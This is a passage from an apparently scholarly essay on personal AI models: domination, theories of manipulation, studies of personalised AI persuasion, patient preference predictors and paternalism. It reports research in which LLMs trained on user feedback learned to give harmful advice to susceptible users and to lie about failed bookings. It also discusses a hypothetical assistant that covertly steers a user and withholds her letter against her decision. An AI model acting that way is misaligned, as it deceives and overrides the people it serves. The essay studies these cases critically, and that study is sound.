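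The strongest defense of prediction is that the same forecast could help Ana. If she knows that she usually gives up in the fourth week, she can arrange to study with a friend that week. The assistant would have to present the forecast as what is likely if she acts as she has before, and update its model when she acts differently. Some people also want others to hold them to their past decisions. A man who quit gambling five years ago may be grateful to a friend who remembers why he quit.

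### Power that nobody uses

Pettit's idea of domination raises a worry that applies even if no forecast reaches Ana or affects what she sees. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, uses the idea to explain what is wrong with the power of online platforms, and *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users. Hoye and Monaghan also argue for this approach in an article on surveillance, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses on its website. They argue that traditional liberal theories of freedom struggle to explain the threat because those theories focus on the state.

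Someone who holds a model of Ana could dominate her even if they never use it, but the model alone doesn't give them the power to interfere with her. A researcher who keeps it on a disconnected computer and has no way to reach Ana can't do much to her, while an assistant that controls her mail could hold back a letter without any model. A model would help someone with that power judge which interference would work and when she would be least likely to notice, though present evidence suggests it would help less than its makers might claim. The holder could also give a copy to an employer or insurer who has power over her. Deleting the assistant would not protect her from this if the company that runs it kept the model.

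The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer offer the best reply to Pettit. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether someone could interfere. Almost anyone Ana passes in the street could push her over, but that does not make her unfree. On this view, she loses very little freedom if the company that holds her model is very unlikely to misuse it.

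Pettit answers that a slave could also make interference less likely by charming his master, but this would not make him free. The example is persuasive because the slave has no other protection. Ana has some protection against a passer-by who might push her, because he would face witnesses and the police. But someone who used her model to choose what she reads might leave no sign she could recognise, so she could not identify anyone to complain about or give a court any evidence.

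On Pettit's account, power over Ana does not dominate her if she controls it. If she asks her assistant to hold any angry email until morning, and can release it whenever she likes, the assistant interferes with her messages without dominating her. The same could be true of a personal model if she could find out who had used it and for what, and could have every copy deleted. Without such control, her freedom from interference would depend on the continued restraint of whoever held the model, even if they had never used it to predict her choices.

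## When does influence guided by a personal model become manipulation?

Suppose Ana's assistant, without telling her, shows her more articles about people who thrived after moving abroad and fewer about loneliness. Every article is true, and the assistant tested hundreds of selections on her personal model before choosing the one after which the simulated Ana most often took the job. Many people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so, and small changes to the case show where they disagree.

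### Four accounts

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls this "hidden influence" view the most influential in the field. Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Others belong to one person, such as a habit of agreeing to things late at night, and a good personal model could be used to find them. Ana's assistant acts intentionally and covertly, and it exploits a weakness if the articles work by making happy emigrants come to mind more easily.

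Robert Noggle argues that influence is manipulative because of the state of mind it is meant to produce. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have proper settings. Beliefs should be true, for example, and guilt should follow real wrongdoing. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is right. On this account, the assistant manipulates Ana if it tries to make her think that loneliness abroad is rarer than the assistant believes it is.

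In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, the articles are less manipulative than a subliminal message because they give Ana something to think about, but she can't reflect on evidence that the assistant has kept from her.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation by AI could draw on, but does not settle on a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it does something like reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve an objective, which does not require a humanlike mind. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of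 how the system is trying to change them. Under one definition of harm in the paper, a system harms a person if they would have been better off overall had it not acted.

Ana's assistant has an incentive to change her wishes if its developer rewards it for her later satisfaction, since it could earn that reward by changing them as well as by serving them. Intent is usually harder to establish, because nobody can easily read a system's plans from its internal calculations. Simulated experiments might make it easier, since a log of hundreds of selections tested on the simulated Ana would show that the assistant had alternatives, predicted their effects and picked the one that best served its goal.

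### Where the verdicts split

Applied to three versions of the case, the philosophers' accounts give different answers.

| What the assistant does | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Noggle | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly shows Ana a selection it regards as misleading | Manipulation, if it exploits a weakness | Manipulation | Manipulation to a large degree |
| Shows the same selection but tells her how and why it chose the articles | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it still hopes to mislead her | Less manipulative, if she can allow for the slant |
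| Secretly corrects what it takes to be an exaggerated fear of loneliness | Manipulation, if it exploits a weakness | Not manipulation | Manipulation to some degree |

Disclosure matters most to the hidden-influence account, but it is unclear how much the assistant would have to disclose. Ana may know that it chooses her articles without knowing that it is steering her towards taking the job, or that it simulated her choice with a model of her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, a general notice that "your feed is personalised" would not be enough, since it leaves out the objective.

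Carroll and colleagues add a condition about whether the person knows of the influence. They call it persuasion if the person knows and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows but does not assent. The coercion label seems wrong. Ana might notice the slant, dislike it and read something else. Nobody has coerced her or tried to, under the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues themselves cite, which is leaving someone only one acceptable option.

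Companies also have a reason to disclose as little as they can. In research by Tang and colleagues, described in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), users often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers unless the chatbot disclosed them. When it did, users trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive.

True information can mislead when it is presented selectively. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that omissions are harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in search results, because a search engine ranks its sources, while a chatbot condenses them into one account and settles their disagreements.

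But every selection leaves something out, and an assistant that showed Ana everything would be useless. There is also no obvious neutral selection to compare with, since she might have read only gloomy articles if she had searched by herself. The reason for each choice is a better guide to whether the assistant is manipulating her. If it includes an article because it answers a question Ana has, such as how people make friends in the new city, it is informing her. If it includes the same article because the simulated Ana gave in after reading it, the article's relevance to her question is incidental.

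The hardest case is an assistant that sincerely tries to correct someone's view. Suppose Ana has read three alarming articles in one weekend and, in the assistant's estimate, now overrates the risk of loneliness. The assistant quietly shows her cheerful articles until her view returns to what it considers accurate. On Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, because the assistant is moving her towards a view it believes is right. But an assistant with a badly mistaken model of Ana wouldn't be manipulating her either, as long as it trusted the model. This is a serious weakness when the account is applied to personal models, which often miss what is specific to a person. Noggle could reply that the assistant wrongs Ana in some other way, such as by being paternalistic. The philosopher Marcia Baron's view offers a way to still call it manipulation, since Carroll and colleagues report that she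 thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

None of the three philosophers requires manipulation to leave the person worse off. Carroll and colleagues also treat harm as a separate feature, because some influences that seem manipulative are beneficial. Default enrolment, for example, greatly increases the number of registered organ donors, partly because people don't make the effort to change the setting. If Ana takes the job and thrives, the assistant may have manipulated her without harming her overall. Leaving harm out of the definition is also practical, because an observer can check whether the assistant hid its selection without waiting to see how the move turns out.

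### Hypernudges

A nudge, such as the organ donor default, is a change in how someone presents options that predictably affects what people choose, without removing any option or changing its cost. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting to each person. The software rearranges a person's options as their behaviour changes, sends the data back to the designer, and refines the options again using trends across all its users.

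Unlike an organ donor form, which is the same for everyone, Ana's reading list could change every hour. If she skipped the articles about happy emigrants on Monday, the assistant could test replacements on its model of her overnight and show her an interview with a former colleague on Tuesday evening, when she usually reads longest. People who object to the form can show it to a journalist, but Ana has nothing comparable to show, and no other user has seen what she saw. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies that tailor messages this finely may generate more versions than they can monitor or later recover.

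Yeung considers hypernudges extremely powerful. Hypernudges are worrying even if they are weak, because they are secretive and changeable, but their power depends partly on how much more effective influence becomes when it is tailored to one person.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

The experiment critics cite most often seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate a live opponent online in short rounds. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent received demographic information about the participant. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81.2% compared with an uninformed human opponent. This means that when the two were not equally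 persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

For personal models, the relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the information. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated gain is still 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%. The experiment was too small to show whether the information helped.

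A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that the gain from personalisation was close to zero. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised the LLMs by putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, by fine-tuning models on conversations labelled with such data and nine demographic and political facts, or by training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. These are the average gains from personalisation and from other changes.

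| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the LLM | 0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the LLM to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Training open models to choose persuasive replies | 2.32 |

With the basic prompt, a conversation moved opinion by 8.34 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the whole effect. It never added more than one point in any experiment, whatever the method. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Giving information was effective, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

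Experiments with tailored written messages have had more mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Any assistant that relies on a faulty model of a person runs this risk. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple baseline, but was highly effective when used to guide how statistics were presented.

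An LLM can be very persuasive without a personal model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who did not know which kind of partner they had. The LLMs shifted political attitudes by 8.2 points more than ordinary people, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

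The LLMs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the LLMs only matched debaters who had spent eight hours training against them. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with an LLM raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

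Five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the LLMs nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A conversation full of factual claims may still be manipulative. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were almost completely unable to tell which partners had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. If so, an assistant that gave Ana 37 reasons to move in ten minutes would be offering her arguments with little chance to think them through, which would count against it on Sunstein's account.

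These experiments suggest that a personal model would add little to what a capable LLM can already do in a single conversation, but the evidence is limited. The 2025 study used a handful of facts about each participant, whereas Ana's assistant has years of her messages. The 2026 study didn't compare LLMs with and without personal data, and nobody has run that comparison with a full personal model. Richer data might help more, but personal models have so far been poor at predicting how a particular message will change a particular person, and the bank experiment could not separate the benefit of personal fit from that of variety.

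Frequent contact may influence people more than personalisation does. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so the number of messages can matter more than their quality for influence on a large scale. Something similar may hold for one person whose assistant is present all day. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an LLM about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's LLM had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the LLM, found it increasingly competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had no effect on how close they felt or on how many impossible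 suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance.

After the first conversation, people with a personalised LLM were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an LLM that seems to know too much too early may seem presumptuous. But the group whose LLM had memory reacted the same way on the first day, when it had nothing to remember. The instructions to personalise may therefore have put people off more than the personal information did.

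### Learning whom to manipulate

A small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how an LLM might learn to find those people. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, talk to users simulated by another LLM. The simulated users rated each conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

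In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most of them approved of sound advice, but the rest, as few as 2%, approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these susceptible users from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions did not directly reveal that they were gullible. It encouraged only them and continued to give everyone else sound advice.

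Standard tests would have missed the change, because with 2% of users susceptible, the model scored the same as before on tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in a flight-booking task. Instead of learning to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk them out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

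The researchers also let some of the models write out their reasoning before replying. This reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often endorsed deceiving users for their ultimate benefit. Although such text isn't a reliable record of why a model acts as it does, the result is troubling for custodial AI. A developer who read the assistant's reasoning to check that it cared about Ana would have found plenty of concern for her welfare.

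The users in these experiments were simulated, and the largest model tested, Gemma 2 27B, is small and old by current standards, but later events suggest that the basic problem is real. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The model flattered users in general, and there is no evidence that it singled out susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues gave their model a description of each user's character, and a personal model could provide such a description of a real user.

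### When people hand over their judgement

Theories of manipulation mostly concern what one party does to another, but people often ask an AI system to decide for them. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using a method that kept people from reading the transcripts.

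Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% for software development.

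In most of these cases, the users sought the influence out. They asked whether their partner was manipulative or what they should text back, then seemed to accept the answer or send the message word for word. Some regretted it and told Claude that the message "wasn't me". The hidden-influence account hardly applies to such conversations, since nothing in them was secret. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as bad in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting on their own values. Their test is whether the resulting belief, judgement or action is true to the facts and to the person's values, which a transcript of one conversation seldom shows.

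Users rated moderate and severe cases more favourably than the average conversation. They also gave above-average ratings when the conversation showed that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgement. These ratings come from people who chose to give feedback, and the study can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, even though users appeared to like such answers.

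Ana might write to her assistant, "You know me better than I do. Should I take it?" The assistant could say yes and draft an acceptance in her style without hiding anything, and she might well give the reply a thumbs up. From the rating, the developer would learn that she liked the answer that evening. She might regret accepting only months later, and the assistant might never receive that feedback.

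## Can a model speak for someone who cannot decide?

Ana can reject whatever her assistant recommends, but a patient in a coma can't, so someone else has to choose the treatment. Bioethicists have discussed since 2007 whether a predictive model should help with that choice, and medicine is now the most developed case for letting a personal model influence a decision made on someone's behalf.

### Substituted judgment

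When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question, what the patient would choose now if they could, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to choose the same. A model could help only with the factual question.

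That question matters most when the medical facts alone don't settle what to do. A ventilator might give an elderly man with dementia another good year or a few weeks of discomfort, and whether to take the risk depends on what he cares about. He could have recorded his wishes in an advance directive, but most people never write one. Even when they do, the document often doesn't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out.

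Relatives therefore have to guess, and they often guess wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in calling surrogates no more reliable than chance. But 68% is a poor record for life-and-death decisions, and many surrogates find making these decisions very distressing.

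### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would not need anything the patient had written. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. Software would then compare an unconscious patient with the respondents and estimate how likely the patient was to prefer each treatment. Sharadin (2018) gives a simplified example in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. If the patient is an unmarried 34-year-old man with a college degree, and 90% of such men prefer one treatment to another, the software predicts with 90% confidence that he does too.

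In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version called the P4. A developer would fine-tune an LLM on the patient's emails, blog posts and other personal data, and could add the patient's answers to hypothetical treatment questions or information from relatives. Doctors or family members would describe the medical situation, and the model would output the patient's likely preference, perhaps with reasons. Earp and colleagues want this output to be one piece of evidence, with the family and the medical team still responsible for the decision. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the group's 2026 defence of the idea, as did Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

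Either predictor would help most when a patient has no family or friends, because the decision may otherwise fall to a doctor who has never heard the patient speak.

### Tests so far

*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no clinic had adopted a patient preference predictor 18 years after the first proposal. The best evidence comes from a prototype by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information likely to appear in medical records, and a third added more about the individual's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

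How much the best model achieved depends on how many people gave the most common answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of older Swiss respondents in the same survey programme said they would want resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone in that sample would have been right equally often. If the two samples are similar, the best model improved on this guess by only about five percentage points.

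That prototype used conventional machine learning on survey answers. Earp and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that they had not yet finished and tested their own LLM version, and there appears to be no published test of one since, on patients or volunteers. They are encouraged by Park and colleagues' interview-based models, saying that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than that of most human surrogates. But that figure is normalised, and the unadjusted accuracy was about 69%, close to the surrogates' 68%. Those two figures aren't directly comparable either, because many of Park and colleagues' questions had more than two possible answers.

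*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project at Harborview, an American hospital, that was still "in the conceptual phase." Its models would use records the hospital already keeps. The modest goal was to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do. The researcher, Ahmad, could check a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed it, which leaves out everyone who died after doctors withdrew treatment. Survivors' answers are also imperfect evidence because the illness may have changed what they want.

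### Group statistics and individual wishes

Predicting a patient's wishes from their age or education can seem disrespectful even if the prediction is accurate. Sharadin compares it to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car and one company operates 99% of the blue buses in her city. Most American courts would not find against the company on that evidence alone. One explanation is that the percentage doesn't reflect how the company trained its drivers or what policies it followed. Likewise, predicting wishes from demographics seems to treat them as the product of the patient's demographic group, when the patient may have reached them by thinking.

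Sharadin himself doubts that this is a real wrong. If you learn that public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, you might take wine to a host who listens to it. You are only trying to bring something she will enjoy. You needn't believe that the radio made her like wine, or that she can't choose for herself. This is a good defence of using statistics as evidence, but it would not excuse a doctor who relied on them without asking the family whether the patient was unusual.

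The P4 uses the patient's own words partly to avoid this problem. However, Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that an LLM will answer even if those words contain nothing relevant. It might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and apply this to the patient. The family could then mistake a group statistic for the patient's personal view, especially if the model imitated the patient's way of writing. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. It may be hard to solve, because models in the Funhouse Mirrors study relied on stereotypes even with more than 500 answers from each person.

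### Preferences that change or rest on mistakes

A patient's past wishes may be a poor guide to what they would want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. People may also misjudge what it would be like to live with a disability. In a 2011 study by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, said they were happy. The unhappiest may not have taken part, but the result should still make us cautious about a healthy person's remark that they would rather die than be paralysed.

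Defenders of prediction rightly reply that relatives face the same difficulty, but this shows only that a model need not be worse than a relative. Earp and colleagues add that a model could use data from the patient's last few weeks, when relatives may not have been in touch, whereas an advance directive may be many years old.

Mistakes about medical facts are easier to correct. Only 9.3% of the respondents in Meier and colleagues' survey correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would reproduce some preferences that rest on a mistake. Substituted judgment should be based on what patients would want after a doctor had explained the odds, so researchers could tell people the odds before asking for the preferences used to train a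 predictor.

### Emails, records and reasons

Few people tell their friends in writing whether they would want a ventilator, and many present a flattering version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present themselves selectively when planning their care, for example by emphasising religious values in front of their family. They would add interviews, questionnaires and medical records, and would let people choose in advance which data to include. But *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated end-of-life preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such orders could learn to predict what doctors write instead of what patients want.

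Better data might not be enough to make an LLM predict a patient's choices well. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin argues that being good at predicting text doesn't make a model good at predicting medical choices. Climate models also make predictions, but nobody expects more data to enable them to predict a patient's wishes. Rewording a question can also change an LLM's answer. Earp and colleagues note that wording influences people's answers too, and think that only building and testing a personalized predictor (P4) will settle the matter.

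*Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) objects that even a correct prediction may not be enough, because respecting patients means understanding the reasoning behind their preferences, which comes from knowing them and their history. Earp and colleagues answer that a family can respect a grandfather's wish not to be treated if he fell into a coma without knowing his reasons. A model might also cite an email in which he said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. But an LLM can give a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, so the family would need to see the email itself.

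The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a more basic objection, which Marchegiani discusses. He holds that respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. A casual remark in an email expresses an attitude rather than a decision. If Annoni is right, a predictor can't preserve an unconscious patient's autonomy, and neither can a relative who guesses correctly. Predicting what the patient wanted would still be worthwhile, because treatment that fits their values is better for them than treatment they would have hated.

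Earp and colleagues agree with another commentator, Schwan, that the model should predict which treatment best fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it. For instance, a morbid fear of needles shouldn't prevent an unconscious patient from getting medicine through a drip. This aim is humane, but the usual tests compare predictions with the choices people say they would make, so a model could do well on them and still be bad at distinguishing a deep value from a passing fear.

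### The family's place

In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that relatives facing a painful choice would find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction. They also think disagreement could be useful, since a daughter who must explain why the model is wrong may realise that she is following her own wishes rather than her father's. One reviewer of their article still warned that families might feel obliged to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and recommend starting with small studies that measure this pressure.

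Patients seem to want both the prediction and their family's involvement. In a survey by Wendler and colleagues, 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Another 15% did not want anyone to use it. The question assumed that the predictor would make surrogates more accurate, which nobody has yet shown in practice.

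Some critics would put the effort into advance directives instead. Sharadin would require people to write one before they could receive subsidised non-emergency care. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouraging people to write directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get the care they want.

### Searching the record instead

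Marchegiani thinks AI can help without predicting anything. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, Alice had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, including how recent it was and how serious she was. Alice might instead have told her relatives for years that withdrawing life support was a sin, and only recently confided her doubts to a friend. Fine-tuning would then favour the view she had expressed most often.

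Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would search Alice's messages and show her family what she wrote. The software would divide the messages into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An LLM would turn the doctors' question into two statements, one for life support and one against. The software would then find the passages closest to each statement and display them word for word, with their dates and sources.

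This would be more transparent than a P4, but a P4 might still help when the evidence is weak, a possibility Marchegiani overlooks in claiming that a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. Alice might never have mentioned life support, but her messages might show that she hated hospitals, took risks to stay independent and regretted how long doctors had treated her dying mother. A model might combine such clues better than an exhausted family could. Marchegiani accepts that a P4 could be more accurate, but thinks the improvement would have to be large to justify the loss of transparency.

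The retriever would also have to interpret what it found. Marchegiani's example lists registering as an organ donor as evidence against wanting life support and calling faith important as evidence for it. Neither inference is reliable, but the family could see the evidence and disagree with the interpretation. They might also see evidence of an affair, or secrets that friends had shared with Alice. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person with a duty of confidentiality could check the results first.

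### Why Ana's case is different

Predicting a patient's choice is attractive in medicine because the patient can't object, someone has to decide, and the usual alternative is a relative who is wrong about a third of the time. None of these reasons applies to Ana. She can object, her refusal letter leaves no decision for anyone else to make, and the alternative to her model is her own judgement.

Sharadin describes a medical case closer to Ana's. You have signed an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly your present circumstances, but the hospital provides it because 99.94% of people like you would want it. Since people can be wrong about their own preferences, the hospital's decision might even be more likely than your directive to match what you want. Sharadin still has some sympathy with the complaint that the hospital has wronged you, and he stresses that no supporter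 of these predictors recommends using them this way. Ana's case would be harder to excuse than the hospital's, because she is awake and her assistant could ask her.

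## Can a model justify an intervention the person objects to?

Ana's assistant held back her refusal letter when she was awake, competent and had made up her mind. A defender of the assistant could argue as follows.

1. The personal model shows what Ana would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.
2. What she would want in that condition has authority over what she says she wants.
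3. Her refusal rests on an error.
4. So the assistant may hold back the letter.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A surgeon who knows better than a patient which operation would help still must not operate if the patient refuses. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone is entitled to be in charge because they know best. The argument needs a further premise, that whoever knows what an informed Ana would want may enforce it against her. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their agreement, for their own good, and philosophers disagree about when, if ever, it is justified.

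The second premise relies on informed-preference theories, which face objections. The first premise is doubtful because tests of personal models score them against the person's own answers, so any difference counts as the model's error. A model could do very well on such tests without any evidence that it is right when Ana disagrees with it. To show that, researchers would need a measure of what is good for her that came from neither Ana nor the model.

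### Errors of fact and errors of judgement

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. But he allowed an official to pull back someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. Mill thought this does not really infringe their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river.

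Joel Feinberg distinguishes soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference with a dangerous choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is deceived or delirious, or if a brief delay is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits interference with fully informed and voluntary choices.

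Suppose Ana refuses the job because she wrongly believes that the employer forbids working from home. Her case resembles the bridge, except that the assistant has time to warn her. Soft paternalism would at most let the assistant hold the letter long enough to tell her and ask whether she still wants to send it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals would ask for confirmation when a person might have made a mistake.

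If Ana knows the facts but gives her friends more weight than the model predicts an informed Ana would, her case is no longer comparable to the bridge. The supposed error is now a judgement about what matters in her life, and the only evidence that it is an error is that it differs from the model's prediction. An assistant that treated this difference as proof that her choice was involuntary would be practising hard paternalism, even if it called it soft paternalism.

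Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She argues that if people predictably choose badly by their own standards, respecting their choices does them little good, and the state may sometimes force them to do better. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein calls people who hold this view coercive paternalists and says they think research on irrationality undermines Mill's principle. Many people already accept laws of this kind, such as those that require a prescription for some medicines or forbid workers to take certain risks. But legislators pass those laws in public, the laws apply to everyone, and voters can repeal them. Ana's assistant made a rule for one person on one occasion and didn't tell her.

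Soft paternalism supports intervention by the assistant much more clearly in other cases. Suppose a caller pretending to be from Ana's bank deceives her into trying to transfer her savings at midnight. She may never recover the money, and waiting until morning would do her little harm if the transfer turned out to be genuine. Few people would object if the assistant paused the payment and told her why. It could do this without a personal model, though a model might help it notice that the payment was unlike her.

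### Would have agreed, and did agree

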